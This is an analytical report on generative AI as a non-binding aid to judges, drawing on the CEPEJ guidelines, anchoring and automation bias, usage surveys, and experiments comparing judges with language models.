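# Generative AI in courts as a non-binding aid to judges

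## What courts use generative AI for, and what the European guidelines say

Courts in many countries now use generative AI, which is software, mostly large language models, that writes new text such as summaries, legal analysis or draft judgments. In December 2025 the European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ, after its French name), a Council of Europe body, adopted its *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts*. Under the guidelines, nothing the software produces binds a judge. Its use must not be compulsory, and a judge who decides differently owes no special explanation.

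Output on these terms is non-binding, meaning the judge may ignore, change or reject it without legal consequence or special burden. But a judge who is legally free to reject a draft may still find it easier to sign if the software keeps prompting them, the court president counts disagreements, or it is the end of a day with forty files. The rule's practical effect therefore depends on the software and the court's habits as well as on the law.

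In this report, a suggestion is any output that a judge could adopt, from a list of precedents to a full draft judgment. A recommendation is a suggestion about the outcome itself, such as "release" or "award 2,500 euros". A departure is a decision that differs from the recommendation.

### From search to draft order

Developers train a large language model on vast amounts of text until it can continue almost any passage with a plausible next word. It answers questions the same way, one word at a time. For legal work, suppliers often add retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software first searches a case-law database or the case file, then adds the passages it finds to the request to the model. This makes hallucinations (statements with no support in the sources) less likely, but they still happen.

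In a hypothetical case, a customer sues a garage for 4,000 euros over a faulty repair. The file contains a contract, some invoices, a long exchange of emails and letters from two mechanics who disagree. A generative AI tool can find earlier judgments about faulty repairs, summarise the emails in a page and put the events in date order. It can then analyse the legal arguments by matching each of the garage's defences to the complaint it answers and noting, for example, that the customer kept driving after the fault appeared. Finally, it can draft an order that awards the customer 2,500 euros, gives reasons and needs only a signature.

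CEPEJ lists all these tasks as possible uses, but in its phased introduction, draft decisions come last and are for highly standardised procedures with settled precedents. It also wants courts to start with pilots in matters such as payment orders and small claims where all the evidence is on paper. The repair claim could well fall within such a pilot.

In *Reflections of the AIAB on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), CEPEJ's advisory board of AI experts distinguishes writing support from decision support and acknowledges that some systems do both. A language model on its own can help a judge phrase a decision already made. If it also retrieves outside information, the board sees it as moving towards decision support. Even a summary can become decision support if it omits the only email in which a garage admits fault.

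In January 2025, the board also thought that general-purpose models usually produced drafts in the right form and with fairly good sources, but generally misinterpreted those sources. Models have improved a great deal since, which weakens inaccuracy as a reason for keeping the output non-binding. But the improvement may strengthen another reason, which is that a judge who has found the last fifty drafts sound has little cause to read the next one closely.

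Judges, especially in the United States, were using statistical risk scores in bail and sentencing decisions long before language models, and still do. The scores estimate the chance that a defendant will miss court or commit a new offence, using a formula that weighs a few facts such as age, earlier convictions and missed hearings. Each score is a prediction, meaning an estimate of a fact or event without advice on what to decide, although some courts attach a recommendation to it.

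Most research on how judges respond to machine advice concerns these scores, and it can be applied to draft orders only with caution. A judge given a score still has to write the decision, but a draft order already contains one, so departing from it takes extra work. Researchers can also check a score against what a defendant did after release, whereas no later event will show whether 2,500 euros was the right amount.

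### How many courts and judges use it

In October 2025 CEPEJ surveyed its network of national contacts. Of the 43 member states it approached, 33 replied, and 46 per cent of respondents confirmed that their courts use generative AI. Of these, 74 per cent named off-the-shelf products such as Microsoft Copilot or ChatGPT, and 52 per cent named customised ones; respondents could name both. The uses they mentioned were mostly summaries and other editorial help. None mentioned using it to estimate case outcomes numerically.

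These are shares of countries, not judges, so one court with a Copilot licence may count for as much as a national programme. No whole number of countries out of 33 rounds to 46 per cent, so it is safest to read that figure as "somewhat under half".

The tools under development go further than those described in the survey replies. CEPEJ's *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026) counts 176 digital tools in the body's public register, 51 of them new in 2025. Of the new ones, 33 support decisions and two predict the outcome of litigation (many tools appear under more than one heading). One of those two, from Bulgaria, combines the old kind of software with the new by predicting outcomes from patterns in past judgments and also drafting judicial acts. CEPEJ has had no report of a fully automated decision without human supervision. But it also found that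 countries have no systematic way of collecting data on the tools' effects, so the register does not show how often judges sign drafts unchanged.

The best figures on individual judges come from the United States. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) emailed a short questionnaire to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 federal judges in December 2025, and 112 replied. Just over 60 per cent of these judges had used at least one of the listed AI tools in their work, but only 22.4 per cent did so daily or weekly, and 38.4 per cent had never used any. The next question, which 110 judges answered, asked what they used AI for. The shares for summaries and chronologies come from the legal-technology site LawNext, and the head counts are calculated from the percentages.

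| Task | Share of judges | Judges (of 110) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal research | 30.0% | 33 |
| Reviewing documents | 15.5% | 17 |
| Summarising text or audio | 7.3% | 8 |
| Preparing chronologies | 5.5% | 6 |
| Informing decisions | 4.5% | 5 |
| Editing documents filed in cases, such as orders | 2.7% | 3 |
| Drafting documents filed in cases | 1.8% | 2 |
| Making decisions | 1.8% | 2 |

The use of AI to draft an order, as in the repair claim, is thus rare, at least among the federal judges who responded and answered frankly. Some may not have been frank or may have misremembered, since fifteen judges who had just reported using a listed tool then ticked "I don't use AI in my work". The response rate was 22.3 per cent, so the sample may also over-represent judges with strong feelings about AI. LawNext gives a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, which does not account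 for any such bias.

Jaitley and colleagues also asked judges about their staff. The judges put their staff's use of AI for legal research at 39.8 per cent, higher than their own, though several did not know whether or how their staff used AI. One judge described a law clerk who finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write its own version. That version cited eleven cases, ten of which were fake.

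Newer figures point to wider use, though none of them comes from a random sample of judges. For Thomson Reuters Institute's *Staffing, Operations & Technology* (2026), published in August, the institute and the National Center for State Courts surveyed 116 judges and other staff of American state and local courts. About half of the judges and law clerks used AI for legal research. Across all respondents drafting and editing came first, mostly on public platforms such as ChatGPT. Only just over 10 per cent worked in a court that had built AI tools into its operations, so much of this use is personal improvisation. One judge, who had lost a clerk to funding cuts, used AI tools to transcribe hearings and compare them with the law. (Thomson Reuters sells legal AI, which is a reason to treat the report's forecasts of time saved with some reserve.)

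AI use in courts looks even more widespread in Brazil. Camargo (2026), in *IA já está em 59% dos órgãos públicos*, put the share of judicial bodies using AI at 94 per cent, without separating generative AI from other kinds. On 2 December 2026, Motta (2026), in *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna*, reported data from the National Council of Justice, the judiciary's governing body, showing that judges' use of AI had risen sharply and that only 5.5 per cent of judges systematically disclose it.

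Courts often turn to generative AI because they have so many cases. Galf (2026), in *Judiciário vive transição da IA sob entusiasmo, desconfiança e desafios para controle*, interviewed Roberto Luiz Corcioli Filho, a São Paulo judge who moved to a civil court only because he was willing to try AI on its enormous, repetitive caseload. He and his staff built it into the court's workflow, and he insists that they check everything. He is probably sincere, but any judge would say the same, and no one can tell from a survey whether a check was careful or quick.

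### CEPEJ and the standing of its guidelines

CEPEJ adopted the guidelines at its plenary meeting in Strasbourg on 4 and 5 December 2025. Its working group on cyberjustice and AI, which dates from 2019, prepared them with the help of a Spanish judge, Javier Ercilla García. The group consists largely of judges and justice-ministry officials. According to CEPEJ's *Cyberjustice and AI* page, the group's task is to develop "tools" that give states and legal professionals a framework and guarantees, and the guidelines are one of these tools.

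The guidelines are soft law, meaning guidance from an official body that no state has agreed to be bound by. A litigant could not overturn a judgment merely by showing that the court had ignored paragraph 58. Any weight they carry comes partly from the European Convention on Human Rights, which does bind the member states. Paragraphs 55 to 60 come under the heading of Article 6 of the Convention, which promises a hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal. A national court or legislature can treat the guidelines as an informed reading of what Article 6 requires of software. Governments can also choose to take them up. Spain's justice ministry, for example, invited CEPEJ to present them to the country's judges.

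### Paragraphs 55 to 60

Paragraph 55 reserves judicial power to judges. Courts should not delegate decision-making, legal reasoning or the assessment of evidence to generative AI, which may serve only for auxiliary or preparatory tasks. In the repair claim, the chronology clearly falls within these limits. The draft order is harder to classify because a reasoned award of 2,500 euros already contains an assessment of the two mechanics' letters, legal reasoning and a decision on the amount. CEPEJ nevertheless allows drafts at the last stage of its phased plan, provided that human analysis and decision-making remain mandatory. This is consistent with paragraph 55 only if the judge weighs the case again.

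In January 2025, CEPEJ's advisory board described a safer order of work in its *Reflections*. The judge first settles the essential points, the software turns them into prose, and someone checks that the text matches the points. In the repair claim, the software supplies the figure, which makes the case a useful test of the principle.

Under paragraph 56, the judge alone remains responsible, whatever the technology, and should fully understand the tool's limits and thoroughly review every output before using it. These requirements are demanding. A judge who rereads the whole file to check a one-page summary has saved little time, and judges cannot review a clerk's memo as AI output if they don't know it came from ChatGPT.

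According to paragraph 57, independence suffers when judges feel direct or indirect pressure to follow AI recommendations, and judges should keep the right to opt out of receiving suggestions. The best reason for this right, given that judges may ignore any suggestion anyway, is anchoring, the pull that a first figure or draft exerts on a later judgment. A judge can be safe from it only by not seeing the suggestion. Suppose that the judge in the repair claim would have awarded 3,500 euros on the bare file. After seeing the draft, she goes through all the evidence, decides that the draft's 2,500 is too low and awards 2,800. She has departed from the recommendation, but it has still lowered her award by 700 euros.

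Under paragraph 58, the central rule, AI output "shall never be binding on judges" and its use shall not be mandatory. This is hard to reconcile with paragraph 43, under which procedural law should predetermine the system's use. Paragraph 58 also provides that judges "shall not be required to specifically justify" a decision that differs from the tool's proposal. The word "specifically" limits this exemption, so they must still give the ordinary reasons for the judgment. If the tool proposes 2,500 euros and the judge awards the full 4,000, she must explain to the garage why it owes 4,000, but not why she did not award 2,500.

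Under paragraph 59, the design of the models should not prioritise persuasive power, so as to limit undue psychological influence and automation bias. The advisory board in CEPEJ's *Reflections* describes automation bias as the tendency to accept the machine's solution uncritically and validate its proposals automatically. For example, if the draft order reaches 2,500 euros by deducting a refund of 1,500 euros that the garage never paid, a judge who signs it without opening the invoices has shown automation bias. Checking the file would have corrected this, whereas anchoring can persist even after a careful check.

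Paragraph 59 looks hard for courts to apply. The evidence for it comes from a randomised trial of how well language models persuade people in conversation, not from a study of judges. Courts that buy off-the-shelf products have little say over how the developer trained the model. Clear, well-ordered reasons also persuade partly because they are clear, and draft judgments should keep that clarity.

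Paragraph 60 lists technical safeguards, in proportion to the risk of the system, including rigorous evaluation before any use, independent audits and continuous training. The most important here is the removal of "any mechanisms that oblige or pressure judges to justify" departing from a suggestion. While paragraph 58 forbids a requirement, paragraph 60 also covers pressure, including forms that no statute or court rule would mention. If the judge in the repair claim changes 2,500 to 4,000 and the program opens a box headed "Reason for deviation" that she can close, nobody has required anything of her, and paragraph 58 is arguably satisfied. But if the box returns each time she saves the order, or the court's president receives a monthly list of the boxes left empty, that is pressure within the meaning of paragraph 60.

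The wider ban is worded less strictly, however. Paragraph 58 uses "shall", while paragraph 60 describes what safeguards "should" include and ties them to the level of risk. A court that wanted to keep its box could argue that a 4,000-euro dispute over a car carries little risk.

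## What makes a suggestion non-binding

The "Reason for deviation" box does not limit the judge's legal power in the repair claim, but it makes awarding 4,000 euros slightly more work than awarding the suggested 2,500. Whether the tool is still non-binding depends on whether the word is meant in a legal, procedural or practical sense.

### Law, procedure and practice

A suggestion is non-binding in the legal sense if no rule gives it force. A statute could give it force directly by making the software's figure the award. A rule could also do so indirectly, for example by presuming that the figure is right until someone rebuts it.

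A suggestion is procedurally non-binding if the judge can ignore it without taking an extra step. Signing a draft order takes a minute, while rejecting it and writing her own may take an hour. But she would have spent that hour anyway in a court with no software. If losing the time saved made a suggestion binding, every useful drafting tool would be binding, so the fair comparison is with a judge who never had the draft. By that standard, the box is an extra step, but writing the order is not.

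A suggestion is non-binding in practice if judges depart from it when they should. A high agreement rate (the share of decisions that match the tool's recommendation) doesn't show whether they do. Suppose ten of a tool's 100 drafts are wrong. A judge who signs the 90 sound drafts and corrects the other ten meets this standard, while one who signs 98 and catches only two of the errors fails it. A judge who signs 90 but rejects ten sound drafts also fails, even though her agreement rate is the same as the first judge's. The standard is harder to apply when several answers are defensible. For example, 2,500 and 3,000 euros may both be reasonable awards for a bad repair. In such cases, the best test is probably whether the judge awards what she would have awarded without seeing the draft.

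A tool can be non-binding in the legal sense but not in the other two. The Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which apply to courts across China, treat AI results as reference material only and let users decide whether to use the tools and stop at any time. Yet they also direct courts to support software that warns of deviations in judging standards. A judge may be legally free to ignore the tool but set off a warning by doing so. If she then has to answer the warning, ignoring the tool takes an extra step, and if she starts signing drafts to avoid warnings, the tool becomes binding in practice too.

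Removing every box and warning would not guarantee that judges are free in practice, however. In its Opinion No. 26 (2023), the Consultative Council of European Judges, a Council of Europe body, warned that judges could lose the skill of weighing evidence and come to depend on software, so that supportive technology might become "the de facto decision". The Council was especially worried about tools that show what other judges usually decide, because each judge who follows the trend strengthens it. These warnings were a forecast, but the evidence on anchoring is firmer. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, lists several studies that found anchoring in legal decision-making, including one based on real sentences.

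### From no algorithm to an algorithm that decides

A judge's freedom also depends on what the software gives her. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes four settings, ordered by how heavily decisions rely on an algorithm. In the first, people decide without any information from an algorithm. In the second they see a prediction, and in the third they see a prediction and a recommendation, but in both they make the final decision. In the fourth, rules based on the algorithm determine the outcome.

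A recommendation adds a policy choice to a prediction. In Kentucky, court officers scored defendants on a scale from 0 to 24 and told the bail judge whether the risk was low, moderate or high. From June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for every score below 14, which covered 90 per cent of cases. Judges had previously granted this in only 32 per cent of cases. A legislature satisfied with that rate could have used the same scores and recommended such release only for those below 4.

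In Kentucky, the recommendations made lenient decisions 30 to 40 per cent more common in borderline cases, though judges remained legally free to refuse them. Officers could already give judges the defendant's risk level, so the recommendations should have changed little if they had only passed that level on. Albright argues that when the law recommends release, judges also take less of the blame if the defendant then commits a crime.

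Even a mistaken recommendation can influence a judge's sentence. Albright cites earlier work by Bushway, Owens and Piehl on cases in which someone had miscalculated the guidelines' recommended sentence. The sentences judges imposed moved with the erroneous figure.

The outputs of generative AI can be placed on the same scale, though the fit is rough.

| Output in the repair claim | Nearest setting on Albright's scale | What the judge must do to decide otherwise |
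|---|---|---|
| A list of earlier judgments on faulty repairs | Prediction only | Read them and form her own view |
| A one-page summary of the emails | Prediction only, but further along | Notice what is missing and open the emails |
| A draft order for 2,500 euros, with reasons | Prediction plus recommendation | Reject the figure and rewrite the reasons |
| The same draft, which issues unless she stops it | Almost "algorithm decides" | Act before the deadline |

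The list and the summary, which are not predictions, belong in that setting because they inform the judge without advising her on the outcome. The summary is further along because the judge can read it instead of the emails, whereas she still has to read the judgments on the list.

The scale does not cover whether the judge has to look at the output. In Kentucky, the law that introduced the recommendation also required the judge's call with the court officer to include the risk level, which had previously been optional.

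### Three neighbouring ideas

"Human in the loop" means that a person takes part before an output has effect, but that person may not be free to reject it. An official who must check that the software has applied a fixed tariff correctly, and then sign, is in the loop but bound by the result. An output can also be non-binding without human review, as when a judge never opens a draft.

Spain's rules treat review and freedom of judgment as separate requirements. The Consejo General del Poder Judicial's *Instrucción 2/2026, sobre la utilización de sistemas de inteligencia artificial* (2026), issued by the country's governing body for judges, requires a judge to review any AI draft personally, completely and critically before it becomes a decision. A separate provision protects the judge by stating that the results may not condition her freedom of judgment, directly or indirectly. But the instruction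 also forbids judges to use results that do condition their freedom, which is difficult to obey because a judge may not notice that a figure has anchored her judgment.

A persuasive precedent is an earlier judgment that a court may follow but need not, such as one from another country. It is no more legally binding than the draft order, but it carries some authority because a court heard both sides and gave reasons in its own name. If it does not persuade the judge, the party who relied on it can often expect her to explain why. Under paragraph 58, a party who likes the tool's draft cannot expect such an explanation.

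The draft may also cite a precedent that does bind the court. If it applies a binding appeal ruling to reach 2,500 euros, a judge who awards 4,000 must address that ruling in her reasons. This duty comes from the ruling, and she would have it even if she had found the case herself.

Under the "comply or explain" rule in corporate governance codes, a company follows a provision or publishes its reasons for not doing so. Such a provision is legally non-binding but procedurally binding, because a company that departs from it must explain why. Kentucky's bail law worked in much the same way. To override the recommendation, a judge only had to give the officer on the phone a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk". Even such a light duty would go against paragraph 58 if a European court attached it to a generative AI tool.

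### Four hard cases

If the draft awarding 2,500 euros becomes the order when the judge does nothing for ten days, the tool's suggestion is legally binding, because a rule turns it into a judgment without her decision. The court might argue that she remains in charge because she can stop it with one click, but her silence may mean either that she agrees or that she was on leave. Some payment-order procedures let a debtor give up a defence by not responding, but that doesn't justify treating a judge's silence as a decision, because she has a duty to decide.

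Spain's Royal Decree-law 6/2023 (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2023) lets software take simple steps that need no legal interpretation, such as numbering pages or declaring a judgment final, provided that the court can undo them. But a draft decision has no effect until the competent judge or official validates the final text. The order in the repair claim depends on choosing between two mechanics' accounts, so it needs validation, and a power to undo it later would not be enough.

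A court might instead require the judge to open the tool before ruling but leave her free to disregard its output, which would have no legal force. Opening the tool adds the same small step whether the judge follows the draft or rejects it. The more serious objection is anchoring, which justifies both the ban on compulsory use in paragraph 58 and the right to opt out.

There is still a case for requiring judges to look at the AI's suggestions. Judges already have to consider the parties' submissions, and a compulsory search might find a binding ruling that both lawyers had missed. This argument is much stronger for a list of rulings, which the judge can check one by one, than for a proposed award. CEPEJ itself recommends automatic validation of legal citations, which would be much less useful if a judge who trusted her draft could switch it off.

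In the third case, the tool makes no recommendation. It summarises the emails but omits the one in which the garage admits fault. The summary is clearly non-binding in the legal and procedural senses, because it proposes no award that the judge would have to follow or give reasons for rejecting. But she may now dismiss a claim that she would have allowed if she had seen the missing email, and her freedom to decide otherwise does not help her because she does not know that she has a reason to.

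In *Invisible Judgments*, Dominguez Braswell (2026), a US magistrate judge in Colorado, uses the term "micro-judgments" for the choices that come before a ruling, such as how to order the events and which facts deserve most attention. Each choice makes some conclusions easier to reach and others harder to see. Dominguez Braswell acknowledges that a law clerk's memo contains such choices too. But AI tools usually make them within seconds and present only a polished answer, which Dominguez Braswell considers far more dangerous than hallucinations.

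A judge who uses an AI summary can protect herself only by going back to the file. CEPEJ asks judges to verify that a summary matches the original, and warns of a "bubble effect" in which a judge impressed by the software stops consulting the underlying documents. For summaries, requiring human review therefore protects the judge's freedom more than the rule that output never binds.

In the last case, the judge has one day to decide 80 files like the repair claim. No rule requires her to sign the drafts, and she can reject one without entering an explanation in the software. Suppose she works for eight hours, reading and signing a draft takes three minutes, and writing her own order takes 40. Signing all 80 drafts would take four hours. Each order she writes herself adds 37 minutes, so she has time to write only six in the remaining four hours. If one draft in ten is wrong, eight need rewriting,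 and she cannot correct them all even if she spots every error in three minutes.

Judges were overworked long before the tool arrived, and Kentucky's bail judges decided within a few minutes both before and after they began receiving recommendations. But at 40 minutes an order, a judge working without drafts would finish only twelve files in a day, so a court that lists 80 is counting on her to sign nearly all the drafts. The Council of Europe judges warned of efficiency targets that undermine autonomy, and of data tools that managers could use to criticise judges who miss those targets. A list of 80 has a similar effect even if nobody criticises her. The remedy is to shorten the list, because no change to the software would give her time to disagree.

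### Can use be both automatic and optional?

The CEPEJ guidelines seem inconsistent on compulsory use. Under paragraph 43, AI in the administration of justice should be characterised by "transparency and automation". For certainty and consistency, procedural laws should predetermine its use, and judges should not need to do anything specific to activate it. But paragraph 57 provides an opt-out, and paragraph 58 bans compulsory use. A code of procedure that provided for an AI draft in every small claim would satisfy paragraph 43 but seem to leave no room for the opt-out.

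Paragraph 43 may only be about convenience, meaning that the software is ready when the judge opens the file and she needs no technical skill to start it. On this reading she could still turn it off, since the wording doesn't rule that out. But suggestions would then appear by default, and a judge who didn't want them would have to opt out. If the system records who has opted out, the court's president may start asking why. Spain has chosen the opposite default. The decree-law and the judicial council's instruction both allow the software to generate a draft only when the user wants one. A Spanish judge therefore has to activate the tool, which conflicts with paragraph 43 but protects her better against anchoring.

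On another possible reading, procedural law should settle which tools courts may use and for which kinds of case, while the judge decides whether to use them in each case. The Council of Europe judges recommended something close to this in 2023. They wanted a legislative basis for technology that assists decisions, and any discretion over its use in particular proceedings to be judicial rather than administrative. This approach would reduce the consistency that paragraph 43 is meant to secure, because two customers with identical claims against the same garage could come before different judges, only one of whom uses the tool. It also gives almost no effect to the words about activation.

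Courts could also divide the tasks, so that transcribing hearings and indexing files would happen automatically while anything that suggests an answer would remain optional. Paragraph 57 fits this division well because its opt-out covers "AI suggestions". Paragraph 58 fits less well because it extends to all "outputs", which include transcripts. Summaries pose a bigger difficulty because they look like clerical work but can decide the case, as the missing email shows. Making them automatic would remove the opt-out where the judge may need it most.

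A court could also run the software on every file automatically and let the judge choose whether to read the output. But paragraph 51 calls for all parties to have equal access to AI-generated outputs. If the parties can read a draft that the judge has chosen not to open, a customer who is awarded 2,000 euros will learn that the software proposed 2,500 and may appeal on the basis of the difference. The judge would then be under pressure to explain why she departed from a draft she had not read.

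If none of these readings is convincing, courts have to disregard one of the two paragraphs, and it should be paragraph 43. That paragraph is part of the operational advice on training and uses "should", whereas paragraph 58 interprets the right to a fair trial and uses "shall". The drawback is that CEPEJ adopted the text as a whole.

For draft orders, the best solution is probably for procedural law to authorise the tool and for the judge to decide whether to ask for a draft. This makes practice less consistent, but that is tolerable because judges already differ in how they research and write, and the losing party can usually appeal. For transcripts and citation checks, automatic use has clear benefits and little influence on the outcome, so a court could reasonably follow paragraph 43 for those tasks.

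## Why the decision is reserved to the judge

A legislature could let the software decide the repair claim outright. The customer would upload the invoices and the mechanics' letters and receive an award of 2,500 euros a minute later. The four arguments against this concern authority, responsibility, the parties' claim to a hearing, and error. It is useful to test each argument by assuming that the software decides such claims at least as well as a judge, because any argument that fails on that assumption will weaken as models improve.

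### Authority

Under the argument from authority, judges may decide cases because the constitution or a statute gives them that power and the state appoints them by a set procedure. The state has not appointed the software, and the holder of a public power may not delegate it unless the law allows it. A judge who lets the software decide therefore exceeds her powers, even if the decision is correct.

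According to the law firm Webber Wentzel's *The right to a human judge*, a South African court remarked that handing the decision to a robot would breach the judge's oath and deny the party's constitutional right to be heard by a court. The remark does not bind later courts.

The argument passes the test because it does not depend on the tool's quality. Its weakness is that it rests on current law, so it explains why a judge may not delegate the decision now but not why a legislature shouldn't change the law to let her. European legislatures may have less room to do so, because Article 6 of the Convention guarantees a "tribunal". *A Procedural Right to a Human Judge* (2026) argues that the article implicitly requires a human tribunal and calls for making that requirement explicit, which suggests the point is not settled.

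### Responsibility

A court order can take a person's money or liberty by force, so someone must answer for it by giving reasons, facing an appeal and, in serious cases, facing discipline. Software can generate reasons, but nobody can discipline it. A court can withdraw a bad model, but that is a decision about a product, for which an official must also answer. The developer cannot answer for the order because they have never seen the case file. The judge must therefore answer for it, and she can fairly do so only if she controlled the decision.

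Responsibility for a judicial decision has to mean more than paying for mistakes. CEPEJ wants the state to be liable for harm caused by generative AI in the courts, but a state could pay that compensation even if it had no judges. Chesterman, Bennett Moses and Pagallo come closer to explaining why a judge should decide. In *All Rise for the Honourable Robot Judge?*, they suggest that for some questions the answer may matter less than how and why it was reached and whom people can hold to account.

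This argument holds even if the tool is excellent, but it depends on the judge being in control. A judge with 80 files a day is nominally responsible for drafts she has no time to examine.

### The claim to be heard

The third argument is that a party is owed a hearing as well as a correct result. On this view, a hearing requires a listener who can understand what is at stake and might be persuaded, and software is not such a listener, however well it processes the submissions.

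*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) gives two justifications for hearing the parties. Modern lawyers usually say that fairness entitles the parties to a hearing. The older justification is that a judge who has heard both sides is more likely to be right. Only the modern one supports reserving the decision to a judge, because software that was right just as often would serve the older purpose equally well.

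Tasioulas (2023), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, defends the fairness version. He thinks the debate about AI judges has focused on outputs and neglected explainability, answerability and reciprocity. He begins with Plato's comparison of two doctors. One treats slaves, prescribing from experience and explaining nothing. The other treats free citizens, explains the illness and prescribes only with the patient's consent. Even if both cured equally many patients, the second would show his patients more respect. *AI in the Courtroom* reaches a similar position on the basis of human dignity. It lists among the risks of judicial AI that people may not be heard or receive human judgment or empathy.

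The premise about software is open to dispute. *The surprising case for AI judges*, an interview about an AI arbitrator for disputes that can be settled on documents alone, suggests that such a system could make each party feel heard and show its reasoning, which human judges often fail to do. A party can feel heard without anyone having considered their case, but a judge who signs a draft after three minutes has not considered it much either. Many people with a 4,000-euro claim might prefer a quick decision to a human one, though few would in a child custody dispute. Tasioulas himself accepts that these values do not rule out AI judges in every context.

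If the right to a hearing belongs to the parties, they can perhaps waive it. Meliniotis (2026), in *The Algorithm and the Tribunal*, considers whether English law should enforce an AI system's ruling when both sides of a construction dispute have agreed to it. He is sceptical even then, because he regards adjudication as a human practice of responsible judgment and the state would be enforcing something else. His objection therefore rests on responsibility rather than on the parties' right to be heard.

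### The same mistake in every court

Judges don't all make the same mistakes, so courts find many errors through disagreement, when one judge decides differently from another or an appeal court reconsiders the case. Copies of one model are likely to repeat an error whenever the same facts arise. If the appeal court uses that model too, no disagreement reveals the error.

Suppose 1,000 customers bring repair claims, and in 50 of them the garage promised a refund it never paid. Judges working alone get 100 of the claims wrong, at random. The model gets only the 50 refund claims wrong. It makes half as many errors, but every customer with an unpaid refund loses, whichever court hears the claim.

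This argument works even if the tool is no worse than a judge on average, as long as it is reliably wrong about some kind of case. But better models will make fewer errors of this kind, and a developer can correct one everywhere at once, which nobody can do with a large number of judges. Of the four arguments, this one is the most likely to weaken as models improve. It also supports a non-binding rule only if judges notice the errors.

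### Two kinds of reason in the guidelines

CEPEJ gives some lasting reasons for reserving decisions to the judge, and others that may not last. In paragraph 25, it keeps decisions under human control and says that AI should not handle cases needing novel interpretation, because AI lacks an "intrinsic understanding" of what is true or false. CEPEJ also warns against using generative AI to interpret recent regulations it has not been trained on. Both reasons depend on what the technology can do, and the second is already weak, since a court can supply the new text along with the question.

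Paragraph 26 gives two reasons why humans must decide whether laws comply with the constitution or with treaties. The first is that such analysis exceeds AI's current capabilities. The second, which would hold even if AI became capable, is that the task affects how citizens have decided to govern themselves. The second reason passes the test. It is a version of the argument from authority that also gives legislatures a reason to leave the power with people.

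However, the lasting reason in paragraph 26 does not cover most of a court's work. Whether a garage owes 2,500 or 4,000 euros, for example, has little to do with how citizens govern themselves. For ordinary claims, the guidelines have to rely on responsibility and the right to a human judge, which they protect in other paragraphs.

Other courts hedge in the same way. In *Commentary on John Tasioulas*, Stern (2024), a judge of the New South Wales Court of Appeal, describes a strong belief in most jurisdictions that AI cannot and should not replace judicial decision-making "at least for the present". That qualification makes the "should not" a claim about AI's current limits.

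### Judges and models on the same cases

Two experiments address whether the tool is worse than a judge. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated a study in which Spamann and Klöhn had asked 31 US federal judges to decide a war crimes appeal. The legal issue was whether a commander who aided an army could be convicted only if he had directed his help specifically at its crimes. Some judges received an earlier ruling that favoured upholding the conviction, and the others received one that favoured reversing it. Spamann and Klöhn also described the defendant either as remorseful and active in post-war reconciliation or as unrepentant and scornful of the tribunal, a difference they considered legally irrelevant to the appeal.

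Posner and Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o each of the four versions of the task 25 times. These are the shares of convictions upheld, calculated from the differences and counts they report.

| Earlier ruling points to | Defendant | Judges | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upholding | Sympathetic | 40% | 100% |
| Upholding | Unsympathetic | 100% | 96% |
| Reversing | Sympathetic | 83% | 80% |
| Reversing | Unsympathetic | 88% | 72% |

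GPT-4o tended to follow precedent and ignore sympathy, while the judges did the opposite. But GPT-4o still upheld 76 per cent of the convictions when precedent pointed towards reversal, which was not necessarily wrong because the precedent was persuasive, not binding. More strangely, the judges upheld more convictions when precedent pointed towards reversal than when it supported the conviction, though some of that may be chance because there were only about eight judges per version.

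The study is also limited to a single case. Its 100 runs all came from one model, so they show how stable that model's answers are and cannot substitute for a sample of 100 judges. GPT-4o could not process the whole file and used its own summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent, which may have removed subtle cues about the defendant. When Posner and Saran gave newer models the full text, half of the reruns showed some effect of sympathy, though in one of them the effect was the opposite of what would be expected.

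GPT-4o's decisions resembled those of law students who had taken part in an earlier version of the experiment. Posner and Saran infer that GPT-4o was probably a worse judge than the professionals, since otherwise the students would be better judges too. This inference is hasty, because students may well apply a precedent more faithfully than judges do and still be worse at the rest of the job.

*Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran's (2026) follow-up, used a more ordinary dispute that Klerman and Spamann had put to 61 federal judges. A passenger suffered $750,000 worth of pain, scarring and lost enjoyment of life in a car accident. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000, Nebraska law had no cap, and the judge had to decide which law applied. The court sat in Wyoming in half the versions and in South Dakota in the rest. Wyoming applies the law of the place of the accident. South Dakota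 applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experimenters took to be the state where both parties lived.

GPT-5 gave the legally expected answer in all 200 runs, while the judges gave it 52 per cent of the time. Sympathy did not affect the answers of either, but the judges seemed to dislike the cap, since 31 per cent of them applied it when the law called for 46 per cent to do so.

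Posner and Saran doubt that all of these judges were wrong. South Dakota's standard is loose enough to allow other answers, so part of the gap reflects disagreement with the experimenters. Some judges may also have avoided the cap because they thought it unjust to a badly injured woman. In *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?*, the Californian lawyer Ehrlich (2026) would call that conscience, meaning the capacity to see that a technically correct result is unacceptable and to look for a lawful way round it. He rates AI as at least equal to judges in accuracy, fidelity to the law, disinterestedness, emotional discipline and speed, but says it has no conscience. Whether the judges' 52 per cent is a failure or a virtue depends on how far judges should bend rules to do justice, a much older dispute that no experiment will settle.

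Another result from the follow-up illustrates the error argument. GPT-4.1 chose the law of the parties' home state every time, so it was right in every South Dakota run and wrong in every Wyoming run. Its overall score of 50 per cent was almost the same as the judges', but if Wyoming's courts had relied on it, they would have decided every such case wrongly.

Newer models have superseded GPT-4o and GPT-5, and the newest models did best in the follow-up. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 per cent. It is no longer safe to assume that a judge will apply a clear rule more accurately than a model when all the sources are supplied.

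Models have done worse on other tasks. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal and averaged 72 per cent for factual correctness but under 40 per cent for legal reasoning. Those models are now old as well.

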